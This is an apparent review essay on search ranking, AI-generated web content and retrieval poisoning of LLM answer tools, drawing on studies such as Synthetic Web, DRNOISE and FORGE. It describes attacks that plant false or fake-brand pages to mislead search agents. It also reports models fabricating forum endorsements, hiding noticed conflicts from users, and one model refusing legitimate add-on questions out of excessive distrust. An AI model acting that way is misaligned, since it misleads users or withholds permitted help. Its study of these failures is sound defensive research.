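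Under the manual, harmfully misleading information is also grounds for the lowest rating. A rater who compared the dose page with the official leaflet should give it that rating. Raters need experience as ordinary web users, a thorough knowledge of the guidelines, and practice, but they don't have to be pharmacists. The manual also explains how to research the reputation of a site and its authors. A typical rater is probably more likely to notice that the dose page has no named author than that its figure is wrong. A ranker that learned from such ratings would rank anonymous medical pages lower, including some accurate ones, though for drug doses the benefit probably outweighs that loss.

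The manual describes the results Google wants, which may differ from the results it gets. John Mueller, who speaks for Google on search, wrote in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable commented that they do show which pages Google would like to rank. Google has become somewhat more open about how it ranks pages. *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google gathered its explanations, update notices and feedback forms in one place in November 2026.

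Google displays a notice when a topic is changing rapidly, or when its systems lack high confidence in the overall quality of the results. These notices are useful in a data void because they warn the searcher even when there may be no good page to promote. But they give tips on how to search again, which are written for a person reading the results page. An answer tool that receives only links and snippets would need the warning in a form that its model could act on.

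### Scoring sites by their facts

Researchers at Google have also tried to measure accuracy more directly. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues scored websites by the share of their factual statements that seemed to be correct. Their software first extracted 2.8 billion three-part statements, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), from more than two billion web pages.

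Estimating a site's accuracy is circular, because a site is accurate if its facts are correct, but the evidence that a fact is correct is that accurate sites state it. The researchers therefore gave every site a provisional accuracy of 0.8, used those values to estimate which facts were true, and then reset each site's accuracy to the average probability that its facts were true. They repeated the last two steps several times. They could also start from a database of established facts, which gives a more reliable starting point.

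In the basic version of the model, a site's vote counts for more if the site is more accurate. If a site has accuracy *a* and a question has *m* possible wrong answers, the site's statement multiplies the odds of its answer against any other answer by

*m a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

Suppose that three sites give the maximum dose of the heart drug as 200 milligrams, two give it as 20, and there are ten possible wrong answers. At the starting accuracy of 0.8, each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 40, so 200 milligrams is favored by 40 to 1. Now suppose that the sites' other facts show that the three are right half the time and the two are right 95% of the time. The factors become 10 and 190. The three votes multiply to 1,000 and the two to 36,100, so the correct dose, 20 milligrams, is favored by about 36 to 1.

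The software that reads the pages also makes mistakes, far more often than the pages do. In an example from the paper, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't give it. Five extraction programs of varying quality read these pages and produce twelve results for each country, so a simple count would be a tie. The full model estimates the reliability of each program as well as each site, so that a misreading does not count against an accurate page.

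Dong and colleagues found almost no relation between their accuracy score and PageRank on 2,000 randomly chosen websites. They then checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. High PageRanks were expected for the gossip sites because they came from a list of the most popular ones. Still, the results are decent evidence that links measure something quite different from factual accuracy. Because the hand check covered only high-scoring sites, it doesn't show how many accurate sites the method missed.

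Coverage was a serious limit. The researchers scored only sources with at least five facts, which left 119 million pages, or less than 6% of the total, and 5.6 million of 26 million websites. Some sites scored well on trivial facts, such as that Hindi films are in Hindi. The method also could not reliably recognize sites that copy from each other, because copy detection did not yet work across billions of sources. The three sites with the wrong dose won the first round of voting only because they outnumbered the others. Failing to detect copying matters more now that a language model can produce hundreds of such sites in different words.

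Dong and colleagues proposed their score as an addition to signals such as PageRank. Google does not mention it in its current guide to ranking systems, but the guide covers only the more notable ones. Even an exact measure of each site's accuracy would not identify individual errors, since a site with 99 correct facts and one wrong dose would score 99%. The estimates for individual facts might catch the wrong dose if enough reliable sites had published the right one.

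## How much AI-generated and false text reaches the top results

Researchers have used two methods to test how well search ranking keeps out AI-generated and false text. Some inspected the results Bing and Google returned for real queries. Others built small collections with a known share of AI text and recorded which pages ranked highest. Tests on live engines are more realistic, but only the small collections let researchers compare all the pages given to a ranker with the ones it ranks highest.

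### AI-written sites in Bing's results

For *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random how-to articles from wikiHow between February and August 2025 and collected the top 20 results for each. The results came from 59,046 websites, and the researchers wanted to know how many of these sites consisted mostly of text that a language model had written with little human input.

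The researchers judged whole sites because detectors are unreliable on single pages. The detector they used, Binoculars, gives lower scores to text that looks more like a language model's, but the scores of human and AI pages overlap. Across many pages from the same source, correct classifications usually outnumber wrong ones.

The software first strips out menus and similar material. It keeps only pages with at least 200 tokens of English prose and drops those that mostly repeat other pages on the site. It then scores 15 of the remaining pages and summarizes the scores as nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. A simple classifier uses these to label the site as human-written or AI-generated. He and Govindan trained it on sites archived in 2014, before modern language models, and on copies of such sites in which they replaced the main text with AI text.

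In nine out of ten trials with one page per site, the classifier missed no more than 15.2% of the AI sites and wrongly flagged no more than 0.70% of the human ones. With 15 pages per site, those limits fell to 1.5% and 0.12%. The low rate of false alarms matters because most sites are still human-written. If 5% of sites were AI-written, a detector that caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the human sites would be wrong about one in six of the sites it flagged. The classifier also almost never flagged sites where a model had only polished human-written text.

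Fewer than a third of the sites in Bing's results (18,169) had enough suitable pages to classify. The classifier flagged 13.6% of those as mostly AI-written. At least one flagged site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5%. Flagged sites appeared about six times on average, so they made up roughly 15,000 of the 200,000 results, or 7.5%.

The true share is probably higher, because the classifier couldn't classify most of the sites and Binoculars often fails on text from newer models. When He and Govindan built 67 sites with an updated commercial website builder in September 2026, the classifier flagged none of them as AI-generated, although it had flagged nearly all the sites they built with the same company's tool in 2025. Anyone who repeated the Bing test today with the same classifier might find fewer AI sites even if there were more of them.

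Bing ranked the AI sites only slightly lower than the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11 and an average of 11.7 compared with 11.2. A difference of one place or less would hardly affect whether an answer tool reads a page.

However, this comparison covers only pages that reached the top 20. Bing may have rejected many AI pages before that, and nobody outside the company can see the full set of candidates. Using Common Crawl as a rough substitute, He and Govindan flagged 7.3% of the sites in a sample archived between 2020 and mid-2026, but 25.0% of those first archived in the first half of 2025. Bing's 13.6% is between these figures, so it doesn't show whether Bing filters out AI sites or lets in more than their share. It seems unlikely that Bing reduces their share tenfold, though, unless how-to sites contain far more AI text than the rest of the web.

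About two-thirds of the flagged sites had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023, and these older domains may still have links from their earlier use. A third of these older sites seem to have been unused or dormant before ChatGPT, compared with about 6% of the older sites that the classifier didn't flag. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. HackySackGame.com was an empty placeholder in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries.

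He and Govindan also found 32 nearly identical AI-written sites that carried no advertisements and all linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links. The text on these sites seems to exist mainly to surround the links.

None of these figures shows how much of the advice was wrong.

### Product reviews and search spam

Low-quality pages were common among the top search results before most of the growth in AI text. For *A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and their colleagues collected results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo from October 2022 to September 2023. They repeated the searches every two weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

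Most of the high-ranking reviews used affiliate marketing, in which a site earns a commission when a reader buys the product, and a significant number were spam. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* quotes the researchers as saying that higher-ranked pages were on average more optimized for search engines and showed signs of lower text quality. A high rank on these queries was therefore a poor sign of a good review, though this may not hold for subjects where a high rank earns the publisher no commission.

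That article's headline is harsher than the study's findings. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* reported that Google's results seemed to improve somewhat over the year. Google's ranking updates helped only temporarily, and the researchers concluded that search engines seemed to be losing a "cat-and-mouse game" with spammers. Their data ended before Google's March 2024 policies on mass-produced pages and expired domains, so the study is better evidence of how quickly spammers adapt than of what Google returns now.

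### Searching to check false news

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring false content in live results. In five experiments between late 2019 and 2022, Americans judged whether popular news articles were true, with or without searching the web for evidence. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the study used their most common rating as the correct answer.

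In the first experiment, about 3,000 people each judged three articles within two days of publication. Those encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false.

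When new participants searched for the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checkers had had time to respond, belief in the false ones still rose by 6.6 points. Belief in false articles about COVID-19 rose by 6.7 points in June 2020, even though reliable outlets were covering the pandemic constantly.

In the fifth experiment, people in the search group installed a browser extension that saved their top ten Google results. The researchers counted a news site as unreliable if it scored below 60 out of 100 with NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

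The wording of the query made a large difference. About 9% of the queries were just the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. The article itself accounts for part of the gap, but when the researchers excluded it, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

One of the false articles warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable outlets had little reason to use. Of the queries that included this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the queries that mentioned famine without "engineered" did. Unusual wording can create this kind of data void. This is only one article, but it suggests that a ranker that protects users well when they search for an ordinary phrase can protect them poorly when they search for the phrase a rumor uses.

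Belief in false articles rose among people whose results contained at least 10% unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only highly rated sites. Poor results may well have caused the mistakes, but this comparison can't prove it, because people chose their own search terms. Those with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline and may also have been easier to fool.

NewsGuard rates whole sites, which can publish both true and false stories, so the 38% is not the share of people who saw a false page. Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the fifth. The effect may therefore arise partly because any story seems more credible once a search turns up something similar, which would still be a problem when the story is false.

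Outside researchers raised other doubts in Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*. Danaë Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that people normally decide for themselves whether to search, but the participants did not. Joel Breakstone of Stanford University noted that the fact-checkers sometimes disagreed, and that searching increased false belief more for articles they disagreed about more, so some of the articles may simply have been confusing.

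Google told the magazine that it designs its ranking to avoid exposing people to harmful or misleading information "that they are not looking for". The aim is reasonable, but somebody who pastes in a false headline to check it enters much the same query as somebody who wants to read the story. Google also said that several assessments had found it better than other search engines at filtering out misinformation, and that data voids remain a challenge for all search engines.

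Searching can also help people recognize misleading content. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023) reports that 104 people who watched misleading videos lowered their average credibility rating for the content from 2.2 to 1.9 after an internet search. These people doubted the videos from the start, so they may have searched more critically than someone who half believes a news story. They may also have found more corrections, since fact-checkers covered COVID-19 heavily.

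These experiments took place almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, so people can fill a data void without AI.

### Adding AI pages to the results

None of these studies could count the false pages that a search engine had rejected. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) avoided this problem in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* by building their own pools of candidate pages. The three researchers work for Naver, a South Korean company that runs a search engine.

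The experiment used 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a widely used test collection, and ten downloaded Google results for each question. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, then wrote 20 more pages per question, which were added one at a time to that question's pool of results. By the end, two-thirds of the 30 pages in each pool were AI-generated.

The experiment used two kinds of AI page. To imitate a content farm, the model combined several of the Google pages into a new article and worked in their distinctive keywords. To imitate an attack, it wrote clickbait without using the Google pages, and a second step replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones.

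BM25 and a ranker based on GPT-5-nano each selected the top ten pages from the pool. GPT-5-nano then wrote an answer from each top ten and cited its sources. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each answer agreed with the known one.

Yu and colleagues measured three rates:

- Pool contamination = AI pages in the pool ÷ all pages in the pool
- Exposure contamination = AI pages in the top ten ÷ all pages in the top ten
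- Citation contamination = AI pages that the answer cites ÷ all pages that it cites

Random ranking would make the first two rates equal on average. The results for both kinds of page are below, in percent.

| Ranker | Pool | Content-farm pages: top ten | Citations | Correct answers | False pages: top ten | Citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.2 | 0 | 0 | 68.2 |
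| BM25 | 33 | 42.9 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 14.0 | 0 | 67.9 |
| BM25 | 50 | 68.1 | 76.8 | 69.1 | 24.3 | 0.1 | 66.8 |
| BM25 | 67 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 67.7 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 65.6 |
| Language model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.4 | 0 | 0 | 68.4 |
| Language model | 33 | 45.1 | 52.7 | 70.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 66.6 |
| Language model | 50 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 70.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 69.0 |
| Language model | 67 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 70.2 | 0.09 | 0 | 67.9 |

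When two-thirds of the pool consisted of AI content-farm pages, they made up about 80% of the top ten, compared with the 67% expected from a random draw. The amplification was clearer when the pool was evenly split, with AI pages making up 68% of the top ten under BM25 and 76% under the language-model ranker.

These pages contained keywords from competing pages, which helps explain why BM25 ranked them highly. They may also have been more useful, since each drew on several sources and was therefore more likely to contain the answer than a typical single source. The language-model ranker might also favor them because GPT-5-nano, the model it is built on, wrote them all.

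The share of correct answers stayed between about 68% and 71%. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because the answers remain good while their sources become less diverse. If twenty articles all derive from the same ten pages, they can repeat a mistake from one page and appear to confirm it independently. This weakness is a separate problem from false content reaching the top results, and there was no sign in the experiment that such articles made answers worse.

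The false pages did much worse in the rankings. Even when they made up two-thirds of the pool, BM25 gave them only 19% of the top ten, less than a third of their expected share in a random draw. The language-model ranker gave them about nine of 10,000 places. Ranking therefore added a lot of protection in this experiment, contrary to the strong form of the claim.

The paper also overstates how many false pages BM25 let through. It reports that about 19% to 24% of them reached the top ten, but 19% is the share of the top ten that was false. That is about 1.9 pages per question out of 20 false ones in the pool, so BM25 let through fewer than one false page in ten.

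It is much less clear that the rankers suppressed these pages because they were false. BM25 can't check facts, so it must have ranked them low because of their wording or length. The language-model ranker may have detected factual errors, but it may also have ranked pages low because of their clickbait style or because they didn't answer the question. The two kinds of AI page differed in sources, keywords and style as well as accuracy, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

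A more direct test would take the content-farm pages and change only the fact that answers the question. BM25 would then rank the false versions about as highly as the accurate ones, just as it scores 500 and 5,000 milligrams equally. False pages could fill around 80% of the top ten if they made up two-thirds of the pool. It is unclear whether the language-model ranker would detect them, which probably depends on whether it has already learned the right answer.

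The false pages had little effect on the final answers. With BM25, the share of correct answers fell from 68.2% to 65.6% as false pages accumulated. With the language-model ranker, it varied between 66.6% and 69.0% even though almost no false pages reached the top ten, so changes of about two points seem to happen by chance. The drop under BM25 was only slightly larger than that. It was small partly because the answering model almost never cited the false pages it received.

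### What the experiment leaves out

Yu and colleagues added the AI pages directly to each pool, so those pages bypassed crawling, spam filtering, and scoring by links and site reputation. The ten Google pages in each pool had already passed all of these checks. The experiment therefore tested two ways of ranking text, and its results are not a failure rate for Google or Bing.

Those other defenses could have kept out most of the AI pages. The Bing results give some reason to doubt that they keep out AI text in general, since AI-written sites ranked almost as high as the others. But a site full of invented facts may attract more complaints and fewer links than a bland AI-written plumbing guide, so the Bing results don't settle whether the defenses keep out false pages.

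The mix of 20 new pages and ten old ones was also artificial. A common question about a well-known drug has far more than ten accurate pages, so an attacker would have to write a very large number to make up two-thirds of the candidates. The mix is quite realistic for a data void, but links and reputation give little protection there anyway.

In the experiment, GPT-5-mini compared each of the 10,000 pages from Google with the reference answer to one question, and judged 51.69% of them "correct". The remaining pages were not necessarily false. An accurate page about a drug's side effects might fail if the question was about its dose. MS MARCO also dates from 2016, so some of its reference answers may be out of date, and a page with newer information could fail.

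The other two pools support this reading. The content-farm pages scored 66.79%, although the model had written them from the same Google pages. Copying from several pages raises the chance that the answer appears somewhere, but doesn't make the facts more accurate. Of the deliberately misleading pages, 38.44% passed as correct. The rewriting step had probably changed facts that didn't matter for the question, or the judge was lenient.

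The 51.69% is roughly the share of Google results from which a reader could have taken the reference answer, which is useful for comparing the pools. It also means that the gap in accuracy between the Google pages and the "false" pages was only about 13 percentage points on the user's question, which is another reason not to conclude that the rankers detected falsehood.

### Retrievers that rank AI text higher

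The content-farm pages may have ranked well because of their content or because of their language-model style. Dai, Zhou and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of style in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023). They asked language models to rewrite every document in two test collections, one of scientific abstracts and one of Wikipedia passages, without changing the meaning. They then mixed the originals with the rewrites and ran the collections' queries on the mixture.

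For a sample of 100 queries, raters who didn't know which was which judged a human-written text and its AI rewrite equally relevant in 98% to 100% of cases. A neutral retriever should therefore put each version first about equally often. But TAS-B, a retriever that compares embeddings, put a relevant human abstract first for 20.0% of the science queries and a relevant AI rewrite first for 31.7%. Dai and colleagues found this bias, which they called source bias, in all four embedding-based retrievers they tested.

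BM25 had the opposite bias, with 26.7% for human text and 21.0% for the AI rewrites. But when monoT5, a slower and more thorough model, reordered BM25's top 100 results, it put a relevant AI version first about twice as often as a relevant human one (39.7% to 19.7%). So a second ranking stage can reverse the bias of the first.

To study what might happen over time, Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, took 200 questions from each of four test sets and added five AI-written documents per question to a human-written collection. The AI-written documents immediately took between 81% and 86% of the top five places with BGE, an embedding-based retriever, and between 20% and 58% with BM25. The researchers then had the system answer the questions from what it had retrieved, added its answers to the collection, and repeated the process.

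After ten rounds of adding AI-generated documents, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. Some of this was inevitable, because the researchers added no new human text and ended with roughly 50 AI documents for each question, enough to fill every place. The AI documents were also written to answer the test questions directly, while the human documents were written for other purposes. The result therefore applies more to a web where people stop writing than to the present one.

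They also found, more worryingly for accuracy, that errors became entrenched even though the share of correct answers hardly changed over the ten rounds. By the last round, the top five documents almost always included the right answer for questions that the models answered correctly, but almost never for those they answered wrongly, because the models' earlier wrong answers had pushed the correct documents down. A stable average can therefore hide questions for which correct information has become very hard to find.

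Later studies confirm source bias for one large family of retrievers but not for all retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result and noticed that all the affected retrievers had been trained on MS MARCO. They then tested retrievers that had not yet had that training. One of them, Contriever, ranked human text higher on both collections before training on MS MARCO and AI text higher on both afterward. Other retrievers without that training favored AI text on one collection and human text on the other.

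*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on examples that people had marked as relevant favored AI text on every dataset, although not always by a statistically significant margin. General-purpose retrievers and those trained without such examples gave mixed results.

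The retrievers favored AI text consistently but modestly. Huang and colleagues measured the shares of AI and human text in the top five results, giving higher-ranked results more weight. The AI share averaged about 55% across the five retrievers and 14 datasets, and was about two-thirds in the most extreme case.

Their explanation starts with training, in which such a retriever learns to score passages that people marked as relevant above other passages. In MS MARCO, the relevant passages also tend to have more predictable wording and slightly more specific terms. AI text has the same two traits, so the retriever can learn to give it higher scores for a style that happened to go with relevance in training.

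Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to predictable wording. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, which means text that a language model can easily predict. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own internal representations and found that it matched relevance little better than chance. Huang and colleagues found only a very weak link between perplexity and retrieval scores, with correlations of about −0.02 to −0.03. Predictable wording is probably one of several traits involved.

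BM25's apparent tendency to rank human text higher depends on whether a human or a model wrote the query. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested BM25 and three similar methods on eight datasets, using both the original human queries and GPT-4 rewordings of them. The methods tended to rank human documents higher for human queries and AI documents higher for AI queries. This makes sense because the methods match words, and a model is likely to use the same words in a query as in a document.

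The finding matters for answer tools because they write their own queries. Rewriting a question can keep a rumor's phrases, such as "engineered famine", out of the search, but it may also make the word matching favor AI-generated pages.

How far this applies to commercial search is uncertain. Google and Microsoft don't publish their full rankers, and the AI-written sites in Bing's results ranked very slightly lower than the others. The bias is a more immediate concern for companies that build their own systems with freely available retrievers, because many of these were trained on MS MARCO.

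Source bias also does not depend on whether a page is true. An affected retriever would give a small advantage to a model-written page with the wrong dose of the heart drug over the official, human-written leaflet. It would give the same advantage to an accurate page if a pharmacist had a model rewrite the leaflet. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing training examples with more evenly matched styles, and by removing the part of each embedding that reflects style. Either fix would remove the wrong page's advantage, but neither would make the retriever put the correct dose first.

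## What a model does with a false page it has retrieved

When the ranker lets a false page through, the answer depends on how the model uses it. The model that Yu and colleagues tested almost never cited the false pages it received, but in other experiments a single false page turned most of a model's correct answers into wrong ones. Much of the difference between these results comes from what the model had learned in training and which other pages it was given.

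### One false article among thousands

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models on questions whose answers they could not have learned in training. The study used GPT-5 to generate four imaginary webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites about laws, companies and court cases that don't exist. About 43% of the sites were unreliable by design. The study dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four tries, which left 587 questions.

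The models had up to 100 rounds to run searches, each returning ten results, and open any article. Shah and Ozgur then repeated the test, changing it only by putting a false article, written for that question, at the top of the first search's results. All the accurate articles stayed available.

In one worked example, the question is what the maximum penalty is under an invented law on AI agents. Four articles on different sites give it as $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a made-up study, and claims that the lower figure comes from an early draft of the law. GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the wrong figure.

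The table shows the share of correct answers over ten attempts at each question.

| Model | Ordinary results | One false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly in either condition. GPT-5 barely searched more when its sources conflicted, averaging 6.61 tool calls compared with 6.45 otherwise, and the models stayed confident in their wrong answers. More searching would not always have helped. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls to put some regulatory events in order and still got the order wrong.

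People using the same search tool scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. The test was small, with 50 questions from one of the four worlds, and its description seems incomplete, because nobody can score exactly 93% on 50 questions marked right or wrong. Still, the gap between 93% and 18% is so large that a better study probably wouldn't close it. Both the people and the models were told to be skeptical and to expect errors in some articles, so a missing warning doesn't explain the gap.

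All six models came from OpenAI, and the newest, GPT-5, dates from August 2025.

### Newer models, and answers that take work to find

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found drops at least as large. Its 100 tasks are harder in one respect, because no accurate document states the answer. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The model has to work this out from certificates and delivery records. The false document, a short trade review, names the wrong supplier.

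Adding that one document cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5, fell from above 80% to 1%.

GPT-5.4 seems to have failed mainly because it stopped searching too soon. It averaged 7.1 searches per task without the false document and 4.5 with it. In every run it retrieved at least one accurate record along with the false document, but it rarely found a complete set. When the researchers gave it all the records and the false document at once, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly. When they added an accurate report that stated the answer outright, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 63.

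The same thing could happen with a medicine. If the official leaflet sets the maximum dose by age, weight and kidney function, the model has to combine several passages to answer a patient's question, whereas the false dose page gives one number in one sentence.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar weakness in "deep research" systems, which search for a long time and then write a full report. The systems included Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open-source programs, each run with three different models. With one misleading document, an average of 54.7% of the reports adopted the false conclusion that the researchers were testing, compared with none without it. Some of the false conclusions concerned methods or results that don't exist, so the models had no stored knowledge to check them against.

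Neither study includes the most capable models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Fake brands in real pages

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) studied shopping advice after a Chinese television exposé of firms that plant reviews of fake products. These firms sell generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of shaping web content so that answer tools repeat or recommend it.

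Luo and Chen's benchmark, FORGE, covers 225 kinds of product and service, from phones to restaurants. For each kind, they saved ten real search results, mostly in Chinese. In the top three pages, they replaced the main brand with an invented one and left the rest of the text unchanged. They gave the ten pages to 12 models, nearly all from late 2025 or 2026, and asked for five recommendations. They counted it as a failure if a model's answer included the invented brand.

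The fooled rate ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral-3R, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). GPT-5.4 was at 20.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.6%. Larger models were not always harder to fool, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was fooled about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. When models recommended the fake brand, they listed it first 57% of the time.

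Some models also made up reasons to trust the brand. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended a fake brand of screen protector and added that users in online communities or forums often suggested it. None of the altered pages contained such a claim.

These pages were unusually convincing because most of the text was a genuine review of a real product. The models could not search again, so the rates measure only how they read a fixed set of pages. A complete answer tool might do better or worse.

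### What the model already knows

The fooled rate in FORGE varied about as much by subject as by model. Averaged over the 12 models, it was 22.8% for phones and computers and 81.7% for restaurants. Luo and Chen suspected that models resist fake brands in markets where they know the real ones. To test this, they asked six models for recommendations without any pages and measured how far the answers agreed. If *A* and *B* are the sets of brands that two models name, their overlap is

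|*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ |*A* ∪ *B*|

Two models that each name five brands and have three in common would score 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43. Across the 15 categories, the correlation between average overlap and fooled rate was −0.65, so fake brands did better where the models agreed less about which real brands were good. Agreement is only an indirect measure of knowledge, but the result fits the other experiments. Shah and Ozgur's models, for example, had no prior information about the invented laws and did very badly.

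When a model does know the answer, one false passage seems to do much less damage. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, began with 100 questions about common misconceptions and kept the 74 that GPT-4o answered correctly from memory. The model then answered them again with three passages to read. The reported rates correspond to these numbers of errors:

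| False passages out of three | Wrong answers out of 74 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28 |
| 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 42 |

Surprisingly, GPT-4o made 28 errors even when none of the passages were false. Adding one false passage led to only three more. Yigit-Sert collected the Wikipedia passages automatically, and some were probably incomplete or irrelevant. GPT-4o is also an old model, from 2024.

Accurate text that answers a slightly different question can mislead newer systems too. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added such pages to the collections that search agents used, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. Checking whether pages are true would not prevent these errors, because the added pages were accurate. Some of the damage in experiments with false pages may therefore come from text that looks like an answer, whether or not it is true.

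People use web search partly because a model's memory is out of date, so trusting memory whenever a page contradicts it may not be the safest policy. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports tests in which systems that followed the retrieved text performed very badly when it was wrong, while a system that put memory first gained nothing when the text was right.

A model trained on text that gives the heart drug's maximum dose as 20 milligrams may well reject a page that gives 200. But if the regulator has just lowered the maximum to 10, the model has to use the figure from an updated page over the one from its training.

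### How believable the false page is

Early experiments made models look more resistant to false text than they are. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts how the evidence changed. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to ignore the change and answer from memory. In 2024, Xie and colleagues showed that this happened because the substitutions were crude, and that models readily accepted false evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

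*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. They accepted openly counterfactual claims least often and a set of false claims about psychology most often. They were also least likely to point out a conflict when given the psychology claims. GPT-5.4 mentioned conflicts more often than the other four models. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user, who then had no reason to check.

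The apparent source of a false claim also matters somewhat. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 solved 35 of 100 tasks when the claim appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post, compared with 12 when it appeared in a trade review. An official-looking audit report did no more damage than the trade review.

The strongest evidence that models can resist false pages comes from *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 13 models, released between late 2025 and mid-2026, 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They gave the models real Google results but replaced up to three entries with invented ones promoting a particular product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted product or service, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash, which had been the hardest model to fool in FORGE, had the highest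 rate, at 31.4%.

Four models took part in both experiments, with very different results.

| Model | Recommended the fake brand, Luo and Chen | Recommended the promoted product, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to be good at recognizing invented promotional pages. In the second experiment it flagged them as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. Luo and Chen's altered pages gave it much less to notice, since only the brand name was false. When they replaced whole pages with invented reviews, they fooled 11 of the 12 models more often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less often. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including their main language and whether the model could search again. A good score on one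 is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in general.

Some of Claude's resistance may also come from excessive distrust. Chen and colleagues asked Claude to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, without planting any false pages. It gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers to the same questions, but when the researchers planted pages about invented add-ons, it recommended installing them in all ten cases.

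### Rank and the number of false pages

Luo and Chen found that a single altered page fooled six open-weight models in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model, when it was the top search result. When it ranked second to tenth, it had almost no effect, and the models were fooled in 1% to 4% of cases. Luo and Chen ran this test only on digital products, where models' knowledge is relatively good, so one page might have more effect elsewhere.

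Pages that anyone can write, such as forum posts and blogs, were also most common in first place. They made up at least 52.4% of first results in the Chinese searches, compared with 25.3% of second results and 18.7% of results four to ten. A dishonest seller may therefore not need a trusted site of their own, but they still have to get the post to the top, which the experiment assumed they could do.

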